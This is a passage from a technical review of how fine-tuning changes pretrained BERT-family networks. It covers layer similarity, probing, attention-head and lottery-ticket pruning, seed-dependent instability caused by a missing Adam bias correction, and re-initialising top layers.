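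They applied the same comparison to a task's training and test examples, which come from the same source. In an intermediate-sized BERT, the correlation between the two sets for preposition function fell from 0.82 before fine-tuning to 0.44 after. This was also the only case in the study where fine-tuning lowered a probe's accuracy, from 86.3% to 85.1%. It resembles feature distortion within a single distribution, since the features changed differently for training examples than for new ones. But the correlation fell on the other tasks too, usually without any loss of accuracy. For preposition role, it fell from 0.84 to 0.54 while accuracy rose slightly.

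### Blocks of similar layers

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, used CKA to compare the layers within each fine-tuned network. They studied three relatives of BERT on 12 tasks, comparing each layer's vector for the special marker that stands for the whole sentence. In RoBERTa and in ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, the layers fell into two blocks on nearly every task, with similar activations within a block but not between blocks. In one 24-layer ALBERT network, the lower block covered roughly the first ten layers. The lower block resembled the pretrained network, and the upper block resembled none of its layers.

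A block of similar upper layers may only mean that the network has already reached its answer. Suppose a task has two labels with equally many examples of each, and a layer represents every positive example by the vector u and every negative one by −u. The similarity of two examples is then ‖u‖² if their labels agree and −‖u‖² if they differ. Another layer that uses v and −v instead gives the same similarities up to a constant factor, which CKA ignores, so the CKA between the two layers is 1 even if u and v are unrelated. This may also be why Phang and colleagues found that the upper layers of two separately fine-tuned copies resembled each other, though they attribute the similarity to the shared pretrained start.

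Their truncation experiment fits this reading. They took the marker's vector from a lower layer and passed it to the already trained task head, with no further training. On Yelp reviews, RoBERTa without its top four layers scored 95.5, against 96.1 for the whole network. A new task head trained on the same layers of the pretrained network did very poorly, so fine-tuning had put the answer in the marker's vector at those layers.

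ELECTRA, the third network, showed few such blocks and lost accuracy quickly when the researchers removed even one or two layers. It was pretrained to spot words that another network had replaced. Phang and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference, but they did not test it.

Their results look more drastic than those of Merchant and colleagues, but they measured a different vector. RoBERTa's pretraining, unlike BERT's, included no task about whole sentences, so its marker's vector had not been trained to summarise a sentence and had to change a great deal to become useful. Merchant and colleagues compared the vectors of randomly chosen word pieces, most of which don't serve as sentence summaries in the new task.

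### Properties that a network keeps but does not use

Merchant and colleagues used probes to show that syntax remains available after fine-tuning. Other researchers had found that networks fine-tuned on MNLI often get their answers from shortcuts. Merchant and colleagues cite work by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen in which such networks seemed to rely on word overlap. A network that did so would judge that "the lawyer thanked the judge" implies "the judge thanked the lawyer", because the words are the same. Merchant and colleagues conclude that linguistic features survive fine-tuning but may not always affect the final prediction. They infer this from the two sets of experiments, since they did not test their own networks for shortcuts.

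Kovaleva and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they intervened in the network. They used 473 annotated sentences to search pretrained BERT for attention heads that link a word to its semantic roles, for instance "agitated" to the person who is agitated. Two of the 144 heads stood out. After fine-tuning, they disabled each one separately by forcing it to attend equally to every word, and accuracy did not fall on any of their tasks. The fine-tuned networks apparently did not need this information from either head, although another head could have supplied it, since the researchers did not disable both together.

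The networks for sentence similarity and for RTE, the small entailment dataset, relied on the same two attention heads, in layers 2 and 4. The researchers inspected these heads by hand and saw that each gave high weight to words occurring in both sentences. This matches the shortcut from the MNLI studies and suggests that an entailment network can get much of its accuracy by comparing words.

A change in a probe's score is also hard to interpret. Mosbach and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell from BERT's activations that two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. They gave the probe either the marker's vector or the average of all the words' vectors. After fine-tuning on grammaticality, the mean score over layers 7 to 12 rose by 4.7 points with the marker's vector and by 1.5 with the averaged vector. Even after this gain, the marker's vector did not score significantly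 higher than the averaged vector had in pretrained BERT. Fine-tuning had therefore mostly gathered existing information into the marker and taught the network little new about word order. In RoBERTa, the marker's attention in the last three layers also spread over more words, which would bring more of their information into the marker.

Drops in the score are just as ambiguous. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on movie reviews lowered the same score by 7.2 points using the marker and 4.9 using the average. Mosbach and colleagues note that the information may have been lost, or may only have changed into a form that a linear probe can't detect.

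### Do the lower layers stay fixed?

Several studies agree with Merchant and colleagues that fine-tuning changes BERT's lower layers little. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) found that fine-tuning affected the higher layers more, in both activations and attention. It also found that networks with their bottom layers frozen performed about as well as fully fine-tuned ones and trained faster. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) compared several BERT networks with one another and found that layers 1 to 6 stayed similar after fine-tuning, while the largest distance among layers 7 to 12 doubled.

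Using simple classifiers, Peters and colleagues found that the labels became easier to predict at every layer, which is evidence against a strict version of this claim. A small change in a lower layer can help with the task and still barely affect an overall similarity score. The freezing experiments show that the network can usually do without such changes, but they don't show that the changes are absent.

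Measuring the weights gives a different answer again. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) found that fine-tuning on GLUE tasks takes only 100 to 10,000 steps and changes the weights in every layer of BERT very little. The deeper layers changed more when measured by the sum of absolute changes, but the shallow layers changed more when measured by the angle between old and new weights. Small changes in weights can still produce large changes in activations, especially in the deeper layers, where the effects of all the layers below add up.

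Findings disagree most about networks other than BERT. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, trained probes for parts of speech and phrases on every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a transformer pretrained to predict words in varying orders. Fine-tuning BERT on most tasks left the probes' scores intact up to layer 9. Fine-tuning it on MNLI lowered them between layers 5 and 7, even though Merchant and colleagues had found that MNLI changed BERT's activations least. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the scores began to fall at layer 5, and the worst drops exceeded 35% and 70%, respectively.

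The information had mostly become concentrated in fewer places. Durrani and colleagues ranked single activations by how much they helped a probe recognise parts of speech. A probe using the most informative 5% still reached about 95% accuracy in all three networks after every task. With the least informative 5%, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 10.3% in XLNet after QNLI and from 95.3% to 60.4% in RoBERTa after movie reviews, but it never fell below 93.9% in BERT. BERT apparently stores the same linguistic information in many places, so fine-tuning can overwrite some copies without lowering a probe's accuracy. The mild changes that Merchant and colleagues measured may therefore be due as much to BERT's redundancy as to fine-tuning itself.

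## What do pruned versions of BERT show about reuse?

Durrani and colleagues inferred from probes that BERT stores the same linguistic information in many places. Pruning tests such redundancy more directly by removing parts of a trained network. If the network still does its task without some of its weights or attention heads, those parts were unnecessary as long as the rest remained. Researchers also hoped that pruning would show which part of pretrained BERT a new task reuses.

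### Removing attention heads

In a transformer layer, the outputs of all the attention heads are added together. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a switch ξ_h in front of each one:

output = Σ_h ξ_h Att_h(x)

Att_h(x) is the output of attention head h for input x. Setting ξ_h to 0 removes that head, and keeping ξ_h at 1 for every head gives the original network.

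"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" tested a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI by switching off its 144 attention heads one at a time. Most removals hardly changed the accuracy, and a few raised it. A second test kept only the best attention head in a single layer and switched off the other 11. The largest loss in any layer was 0.96 percentage points, and none of the losses was statistically significant. A translation network lost more on this test. Keeping only one attention head in its last layer of attention to the source sentence lowered its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, from 36.05 to 22.49.

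These tests left all the other layers intact. Removing attention heads throughout the network requires a ranking, because there are far too many combinations to try. Michel and colleagues scored each attention head by how strongly the loss L reacts to its switch, which by the chain rule is

I_h = E | Att_h(x)ᵀ ∂L/∂Att_h(x) |

where E is the average over training examples. The absolute value matters because an attention head that helps on one sentence and hurts equally on another would otherwise score zero. One forward and one backward pass per example give the scores for all the attention heads.

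BERT could lose 40% of its attention heads, removed 10% at a time in order of increasing score, with no noticeable effect on its accuracy on MNLI. Removing more made accuracy drop sharply. BERT could lose up to 60% of its heads on movie reviews and 50% on grammaticality and paraphrases, but the translation network could lose only 20%. Attention accounts for about a third of BERT's weights, so removing 40% of the heads removes only about 13% of the network.

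Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more from a translation network by training it further as they pruned. They multiplied each attention head's output by a gate g_i and added a penalty for every open gate:

L = L_translation + λ Σ_i (1 − P(g_i = 0))

The number of open gates has no useful gradient, so each gate's value is random during training, and the penalty uses the probability that the gate is open. A larger λ closes more gates. Starting from a fully trained English-to-Russian network, Voita and colleagues closed 38 of the 48 gates in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, and lost 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, they closed 44 gates and lost 0.25 BLEU.

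Michel and colleagues also removed 80% of the attention heads from their translation network's encoder, without further training, and BLEU fell from 36 to about 30. The two networks differ in size and language, but most of the gap probably comes from the extra training. Voita and colleagues found that some heads took on new roles as others disappeared. For instance, some that had pointed to neighbouring words also began to link verbs with their subjects or objects. A network pruned in this way has partly relearned its task, so its surviving heads do not show how the original network worked.

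Voita and colleagues nevertheless found that attention heads were removed in a clear order, and the last to go had identifiable functions, such as attending to an adjacent word, a grammatically related word or the rarest word in the sentence. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a possible reason why the others were dispensable. In its simplified mathematical model, a network needs about one attention head per hidden feature, and any extra heads can be removed.

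### The lottery ticket procedure

Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019. It holds that a large, randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that could have reached the same accuracy if engineers had trained it alone from the same starting weights. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, asked whether this is also true when the starting weights are pretrained. Their procedure has four steps:

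1. Fine-tune BERT on a task.
2. Remove the 10% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero, wherever they are in the network.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their pretrained values.
4. Repeat until the desired share of weights is gone, then fine-tune the subnetwork and compare it with the full network.

Suppose three pretrained weights are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.88, −0.41 and 0.03. The procedure removes the third weight, which is now the smallest, and resets the others to their pretrained values of 0.9 and −0.4. Fine-tuning therefore influences which weights remain but not their values. Removing 70% of the weights takes about 11 rounds of fine-tuning and pruning, so the search takes much more computation than fine-tuning BERT once.

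Chen and colleagues counted a subnetwork as a match if its score was within one standard deviation of full BERT's. They found matches on all ten downstream tasks after removing 40% to 90% of the weights. They also tested three controls of the same size. The first kept randomly selected pretrained weights, the second kept the chosen positions but gave them random values, and the third shuffled the pretrained values within each layer.

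| Task | Weights removed | Full BERT | Chosen subnetwork | Random selection | Random values | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 70.1 |
| Quora question pairs | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| Movie reviews (SST-2) | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 24.2 |

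The range depends on the criterion. When Chen and colleagues required a subnetwork to at least match full BERT's average score, the figure fell from 90% to 70% for Quora and from 40% to 20% for SQuAD. The only task still at 90% was WNLI, but matching BERT there is meaningless because the dataset is tiny and full BERT scored only 54.9%, about the score from always giving the most common answer.

The controls are good evidence of feature reuse. Shuffled weights usually did better than random ones, which agrees with Raghu and colleagues' finding that the scale of pretrained weights helps by itself. But most of the benefit depended on keeping the pretrained values in their original places. The gaps may still be overstated, because training was about as short as in Kovaleva and colleagues' comparison.

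### Which subnetworks transfer

If each task reused its own part of BERT, a subnetwork chosen for one task should do badly on others. Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning subnetworks that kept 30% of the weights on every task. Only three of the 11 source tasks produced subnetworks that matched the target task's own subnetwork on more than two other tasks. Subnetworks did not transfer better between similar tasks, but those from tasks with more training data tended to transfer more widely.

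The failures to transfer are only weak evidence that tasks use different weights, because the chosen subnetworks were nearly the same. For the downstream tasks, the sets of removed weights overlapped by more than 90%. Many of the failures were also small. With an allowance of 2.5 points, seven source tasks transferred to at least half of the others.

The large overlap probably arises because fine-tuning hardly changes BERT's weights, so the weights that are smallest afterwards were mostly the smallest before. Removing the smallest pretrained weights without any fine-tuning gave a subnetwork that transferred about as well as the one chosen on SQuAD, which transferred best among those chosen on downstream tasks.

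The subnetwork that transferred best came from predicting hidden words, BERT's main pretraining task. On every task, it matched or beat the subnetwork chosen for that task, and Chen and colleagues call it universal. On grammaticality, it scored 46.7, above the 39.4 of the task's own subnetwork but well below full BERT's 54.5. On movie reviews, it came within 0.2 points of full BERT.

Chen and colleagues also tried starting the SQuAD subnetwork from weights already partly fine-tuned on SQuAD. On nearly all the other tasks, it did at least as well as it had from the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning on SQuAD apparently did not damage the features those tasks needed, or damaged them only in ways that further fine-tuning could repair.

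### Good, random and bad subnetworks

A good subnetwork is weak evidence of reuse unless the parts left out of it do worse. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, therefore compared three kinds of subnetwork on nine GLUE tasks. They got the good subnetwork by fine-tuning BERT and removing parts for as long as it kept 90% of its performance. The random one had the same size but randomly chosen parts. The bad one consisted of the parts that pruning had removed, plus a random sample of the surviving parts if the removed parts were too few to match the good one's size. They then reset each subnetwork to its pretrained weights and fine-tuned it alone.

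They pruned in two ways. Magnitude pruning, which Chen and colleagues also used, removes single weights close to zero. Structured pruning removes whole attention heads, ranked by Michel and colleagues' score, and removes the small network that follows attention from some layers.

With magnitude pruning, the good subnetworks did best and the bad ones worst. With structured pruning, random subnetworks mostly did as well as good ones, and many bad ones also did well. The table compares the scores of the bad subnetworks after fine-tuning with those of full BERT, taken from Chen and colleagues' experiments, and an older language network that uses ELMo's features.

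| Task | Most common answer | Older network | Bad, magnitude | Bad, structured | Full BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 35 | 68 | 61 | 80 | 82 |
| QNLI | 51 | 71 | 60 | 76 | 89 |
| Movie reviews | 51 | 91 | 81 | 85 | 92 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 68 | 70 | 67 | 67 | 85 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 2 | 70 | 8 | 60 | 88 |
| Grammaticality | 0 | 44 | 24 | 40 | 55 |

Averaged over all nine tasks, the bad structured subnetworks scored 67, the older network 68, and a randomly initialized BERT of the same size 52. Even the least useful attention heads and layers of pretrained BERT therefore contain much that a new task can use. The paper's title still overstates this, because the bad subnetwork came close to full BERT on MNLI but did no better on paraphrases than always giving the most common answer.

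Most good subnetworks kept over half of BERT, so bad subnetworks of the same size also had to include some of the parts that pruning kept. If a good one keeps 60% of the parts, the bad one has to combine the discarded 40% with a third of the good one. Some of the bad one's success may come from that third.

The two kinds of pruning probably gave different results because a bad magnitude-pruned subnetwork consists largely of weights near zero, which carry little signal, while a bad structured one keeps whole attention heads, including their large weights and the features they compute.

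### Why different parts survive

Prasanna and colleagues hoped that the good subnetworks would show what linguistic knowledge BERT uses. For each task, they pruned five fine-tuned copies that differed only in their random seeds, and measured how far the copies agreed on which attention heads survived. Agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across the tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most attention heads had similarly low importance scores, so small differences between runs determined which heads were pruned.

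Redundancy would produce this result. If two attention heads both link verbs to their objects, pruning can remove either one without loss, and which one it removes depends on details of the run. Each good subnetwork then contains one of the two, but neither is the only head that can do the job. A random subnetwork would also have a good chance of containing at least one. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also cites the results of Michel and Voita as signs of redundancy, and notes that a head's effect can depend on its context.

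When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only BERT's attention heads, 22% of the heads were enough to keep 90% of its performance, but they had to keep 49% when they also pruned the small feed-forward networks in each layer. A head's importance score therefore describes its role in one particular network, and can change when other parts are removed.

They also looked at the attention heads that survived in all five copies. They trained an image classifier to sort pictures of attention weights into types, such as attention to the next word or to punctuation. Irregular patterns, one of these types, could in principle reflect linguistic relations. The correlation between surviving in all five copies and having an irregular pattern was about 0.02.

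This seems to contradict Voita and colleagues, who found that specialized attention heads survived longest. The conflict is partly about definitions, because Voita and colleagues counted attention to an adjacent word as a specialized function, while Prasanna and colleagues counted it as a trivial pattern. Translation may also require more grammar than the GLUE tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two semantic-role heads in BERT and found that it did not need either for those tasks. But the image classifier is a crude test, and Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that combinations of heads could hold linguistic information that no single head shows.

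They suspect that pretraining helps less by supplying linguistic knowledge than by giving gradient descent an easier loss surface, and that the GLUE tasks are easy. The bad pretrained subnetworks scored 15 points higher than a randomly initialized one, so the pretrained weights matter, but either linguistic knowledge or an easier loss surface could explain the gap.

### Training a slice of an intact network

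In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) base a fine-tuning method on the idea that nearly any part of a pretrained network can be reused. They define a slice as a few neighbouring rows or columns of a weight matrix. They claim that training any sufficiently wide slice of a pretrained network lowers the loss on a new task, and that training a small set of slices across the layers can match full fine-tuning. Their method trains as little as one row or column per matrix and moves to a new position every 500 steps.

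Their theorem only weakly supports this claim. Assuming that every slice overlaps with the directions in the network's features that matter for the task, it proves that the loss has a nonzero gradient on each slice, so some small update to the slice must reduce the loss. But almost any weight in an untrained network has a nonzero gradient too. They also show that different slices of RoBERTa's matrices have similar eigenvalues, which measure how strongly a slice acts in its various directions. But slices with the same eigenvalues can act on quite different directions, only some of which are useful for the task.

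The experiments are more persuasive. Moving a slice of five rows or columns to other positions changed accuracy by at most one point. Slices from the most and least important weights gave nearly identical results, and so did slices from good and bad lottery tickets. On seven image tasks, training 84,000 weights of a vision transformer gave an average accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 84.9% for fine-tuning all 86 million. Each task had only 1,000 training images, so full fine-tuning may have overfitted. On a LLaMA-3 language model, Kowsher and colleagues compare slices only with other methods that train few weights, so those results don't show whether training slices matches full fine-tuning.

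SliceFine freezes the weights outside the slice but keeps them active, whereas Prasanna and colleagues' bad subnetworks had to work without the parts that pruning removed. A slice can therefore succeed because the rest of the network already computes the necessary features, even if the slice held nothing useful. Similarly, Kowsher and colleagues report that their method, SliceFine, needs wider slices when the network is heavily pruned or the task is far from the pretraining data.

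## Why did BERT fine-tuning runs with the same settings end so differently?

Prasanna and colleagues pruned five copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Different attention heads remained in each copy. In the larger version of BERT, which has 24 layers and about 340 million weights, the seed could determine whether fine-tuning worked at all.

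Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned this network 2,100 times with identical settings. They varied the starting weights of the task head and the order of the training examples, using a separate seed for each. On each of three small datasets they ran all 625 combinations of 25 task heads and 25 orders, and on a larger collection of movie reviews they ran 225. The task head has 2,048 weights, or 0.0006% of the network.

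| Task | Training examples | Most common answer | Standard deviation over all runs | Best earlier score for this network | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,700 | 75 | 6.1 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 2,500 | 53 | 6.9 | 70.4 | 77.3 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 8,600 | 0 | 10.1 | 62.1 | 67.6 |
| Movie reviews (SST) | 67,000 | 51 | 0.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 |

On the three small datasets, some runs scored little better or worse than always giving the most common answer, which explains much of the spread. The scores in the last column are too high because Dodge and colleagues picked the best run on the same examples they used to report its score. RTE has only 277 of these examples, so a network that is right 70% of the time will typically score nearly three points too high or too low by luck. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*,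 kept separate test data and found that the chosen run scored worse on that data when they picked it from too many runs.

Fixing the task head lowered the standard deviation on RTE only from 6.9 to 6.6, and fixing the data order lowered it to 6.7. Dodge and colleagues conclude that the two contribute about equally, and their figures imply that each accounts for less than a tenth of the variance by itself. The rest comes from the particular combination of the two, or from dropout, which switches off random activations during training.

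Some starting weights for the task head still did well on several tasks. The same weights could be used for all four tasks because each has two possible answers. Seed 12 gave the best average on RTE and CoLA, the second best on MRPC and the third best on movie reviews. Chance would rarely produce that record, though Dodge and colleagues did not find out why those weights worked well. Their significance tests are less convincing because they compare the best seed with the worst, which would differ even if all 25 seeds were equally good.

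Failing runs were usually recognizable early in training. With enough computing power for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best policy was to start 41 runs, stop 30 of them after 30% of the training, and finish the other 11.

### Forgetting and small datasets

Devlin and colleagues had already noticed unstable results on small datasets, and ran fine-tuning several times to pick the best network. Most researchers blamed the shortage of examples, but others blamed catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability at one task while learning another. Lee, Cho and Kang, for example, attributed the stabilizing effect of Mixout, which keeps weights near their pretrained values, to reduced forgetting. If forgetting was the cause, a failed run would be an extreme case of damage to pretrained features.

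Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, tested both explanations. They measured how well three failed and three successful networks, all fine-tuned on RTE, could still predict hidden words in Wikipedia text. The failed networks had become much worse at it, and the successful ones somewhat worse. Restoring the pretrained weights of about the top ten layers was often enough to recover the ability.

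But the failed networks had not learned RTE either. Their training loss stayed near ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a network that gives both answers a probability of one half. If learning RTE had caused the forgetting, the networks should at least have been good at RTE. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that failed optimization caused the forgetting.

To test the effect of dataset size, they fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 examples each from CoLA, MRPC and QNLI, with 25 seeds per dataset. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, only one run failed, on CoLA. A fourth dataset, SciTail, made up of science questions, gave the same result.

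| Training on SciTail | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 23,596 examples, 3 passes | 95.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 examples, 3 passes | 69.8 | 17.9 |
| 1,000 examples, 71 passes | 87.5 | 0.9 |

Training on fewer examples lowered accuracy, but training for fewer steps caused most of the instability. Researchers made three passes over the data whatever the size of the dataset, so smaller datasets also meant fewer steps.

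### A missing correction in the optimizer

In a failed run, only the top layers had large gradients. Mosbach and colleagues compared one failed and one successful run on RTE. The lower layers' gradients were small at first in both runs, but in the successful run they began to grow after about 70 steps and ended nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run. The failed run kept changing its top layers, which explains why those layers lost their pretrained abilities while the layers below hardly changed.

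One cause lay in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m_t = 0.9 m_{t−1} + 0.1 g_t

v_t = 0.999 v_{t−1} + 0.001 g_t²

Adam then changes the weight by α m_t / √v_t, where α is the learning rate. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Standard Adam corrects for this by dividing m_t by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v_t by 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Devlin and colleagues left out this correction, and common software libraries copied their version.

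Suppose the first gradient is 0.5. Then m₁ = 0.05 and v₁ = 0.00025, so the uncorrected step is 0.05/√0.00025 = 3.16 times the learning rate. With the correction, the averages become 0.5 and 0.25, and the step is 0.5/√0.25 = 1 times the learning rate. The gradient cancels out, so the first step is 3.16 times too large whatever its value. At step t, the excess is

(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

| Step | Uncorrected step as a multiple of the corrected one |
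|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 6.5 |
| 47 | 4.6 |
| 468 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 |

With the settings of Mosbach and colleagues, fine-tuning on RTE takes about 468 steps. The learning rate rises over the first 47 and then falls. Without Adam's bias correction, the steps at the peak are as large as if the rate were 0.00009 instead of the intended 0.00002. MNLI takes tens of thousands of steps, and nearly all of them are the right size even without the correction. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that the correction made almost no difference on MNLI, where accuracy was 87.0% without it and 86.9% with it.

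Bias correction made a large difference on the small datasets. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from 50 seeds on each of four tasks, with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the runs on RTE scored below 55%, close to guessing. The correction sharply reduced the spread of scores. Neither team showed exactly how oversized early steps lead to vanishing gradients, but the steps are most oversized at the point in training where the runs go wrong.

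Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss on a plane through the pretrained, failed and successful weights. The failed network lay in a separate basin, with a barrier between it and the successful one. This is an exception to Neyshabur and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned copies of one network share a loss basin.

To fix this, they restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. The table compares this recipe with the original over 25 seeds.

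| Task | Original recipe, average | Standard deviation | Best | New recipe, average | Standard deviation | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

The averages rose much more than the best scores, so the new recipe mainly prevented runs from failing. Zhang and colleagues found that longer training eventually makes up for the missing correction, so the two changes partly substitute for each other.

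Mosbach and colleagues attribute the remaining spread to differences in generalization, because networks with nearly the same training loss still scored differently on new examples. But on RTE, a standard deviation of 2.7 points is seven or eight sentence pairs out of 278, so some networks that scored differently might do equally well on a larger test set.

### Starting the top layers afresh

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the pretrained top layers were also a poor starting point, because Yosinski and colleagues had found that the upper layers of image networks specialize in their original task. They gave random weights to the top one to six of BERT's 24 layers and to the small layer that processes the marker's vector before the task head. They chose the number of layers using held-out data, then fine-tuned the whole network from 20 seeds, using corrected Adam throughout. RTE had about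 2,500 training examples, and the other tasks in the table had 1,000.

| Task | Three passes, all layers pretrained | Three passes, top layers reset | Longer training, all layers pretrained | Longer training, top layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| MRPC | 80.5 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 84.7 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| CoLA | 45.9 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 |
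| Movie reviews | 89.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| QNLI | 78.6 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| Quora question pairs | 74.0 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| MNLI | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |

After three passes, resetting helped on every task, by 14.2 points on MNLI and 1.1 to 4.1 points on the others. With longer training, the gain fell below one point on six of the eight tasks and became a small loss on CoLA. Resetting only the layer before the task head helped a little, but resetting too many layers discarded general features and lowered the scores.

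Zhang and colleagues conclude that the top layers may be overspecialized to predicting hidden words. The results fit that explanation, but a network that kept its pretrained top layers nearly caught up when it trained for longer, so those layers mostly slowed learning down. Random layers may also start better for a simpler reason. Each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so a new layer with small weights passes on most of its input, and the task head can use the features of the middle layers more directly.

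Resetting did not help every model. On RTE, it raised RoBERTa's average from 78.2 to 83.5 and cut its standard deviation from 12.1 to 1.4, but it lowered ELECTRA's average from 87.1 to 86.1 and that of BART, another transformer, from 84.1 to 83.5. ELECTRA's scores on CoLA had a standard deviation of about 20 points with or without resetting, even though these runs used corrected Adam. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ELECTRA at its developers' recommended learning rate, 2.5 times the rate Zhang's team used for BERT. Adam's missing correction therefore explains BERT's failures better than those of its successors.

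Fine-tuning on MNLI first raised the average on RTE from 69.5 to 81.8, far more than any other remedy they compared. MNLI is the same kind of task as RTE but has 392,000 examples, compared with RTE's 2,500. BERT's pretrained features apparently did not equip it to learn RTE from so few examples until they had been adapted on MNLI.

### Which pretrained layers each task needs

Resetting layers is also a way to measure reuse. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, did this with the 12-layer BERT, a model in which researchers had not seen the same instability. In their first experiment, they kept the pretrained weights in the lowest k layers, gave the other layers random weights, and fine-tuned the whole network on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples.

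With many examples, most of the benefit of pretraining came from the early layers, but with 500, the middle and later layers mattered more in most cases. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a replacement for the later layers from a large dataset, but depends on the pretrained ones when the dataset is small. The same layer can therefore look essential or useless for a task, depending on the amount of data.

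Diagnostic probes understated how useful these early layers were. A linear classifier trained on any of the first six layers scored close to chance on all three tasks (movie reviews, QNLI and CoLA). Yet keeping those layers and resetting everything above them before fine-tuning gave large gains over starting from a random network. As in image networks, a layer can be useful even if a linear classifier cannot predict the answer from its output. Probe scores were closer to fine-tuning results with only 500 training examples, presumably because the network then changes little before it overfits.

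In a second experiment, with 5,000 examples, Tamkin and colleagues reset three neighbouring layers at a time, or kept three and reset the other nine. For QNLI, nearly all the benefit came from the first four layers. On movie reviews, resetting the middle layers hurt performance most, and for CoLA the benefit was spread more evenly across the layers. Resetting any single layer made little difference, except for the first layer on CoLA. This agrees with the redundancy that pruning had shown.

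They also shuffled the order of the 12 pretrained layers before fine-tuning. On average, the shuffled networks did little better than randomly initialized ones. Each layer kept its pretrained weights, so the scale and arrangement of weights within layers gave little benefit on their own. This is strong evidence that BERT reuses a sequence of computations in which each layer depends on the ones before it. Raghu and colleagues had found that scale alone gave part of the benefit of pretraining in image networks, but on tasks where pretraining helped little overall.

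In these experiments, failed fine-tuning runs hardly changed BERT's lower layers, which held most of the reusable features. The top layers were specialized to pretraining, so losing them did little harm on the new task. Some of the apparent destruction of pretrained knowledge came from update steps that were several times too large. The feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe is a different problem, because it appears in networks that have fitted their training data well.

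### Do seeds still matter?

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still report variation between seeds, although many researchers do not measure it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models because fine-tuning them is expensive.

The amount of variation differs widely between studies. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.25 points for two language models. It also found that three runs with the same seed differed as much as six runs with different seeds, because the graphics processors did not do the arithmetic in exactly the same way each time. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. The researchers conclude that they had been reporting differences too small to measure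 reliably.

Several recent studies use LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small update beside them. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 60 million weights to write database queries. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.8 points with full fine-tuning and 6.3 points with the smallest LoRA update.

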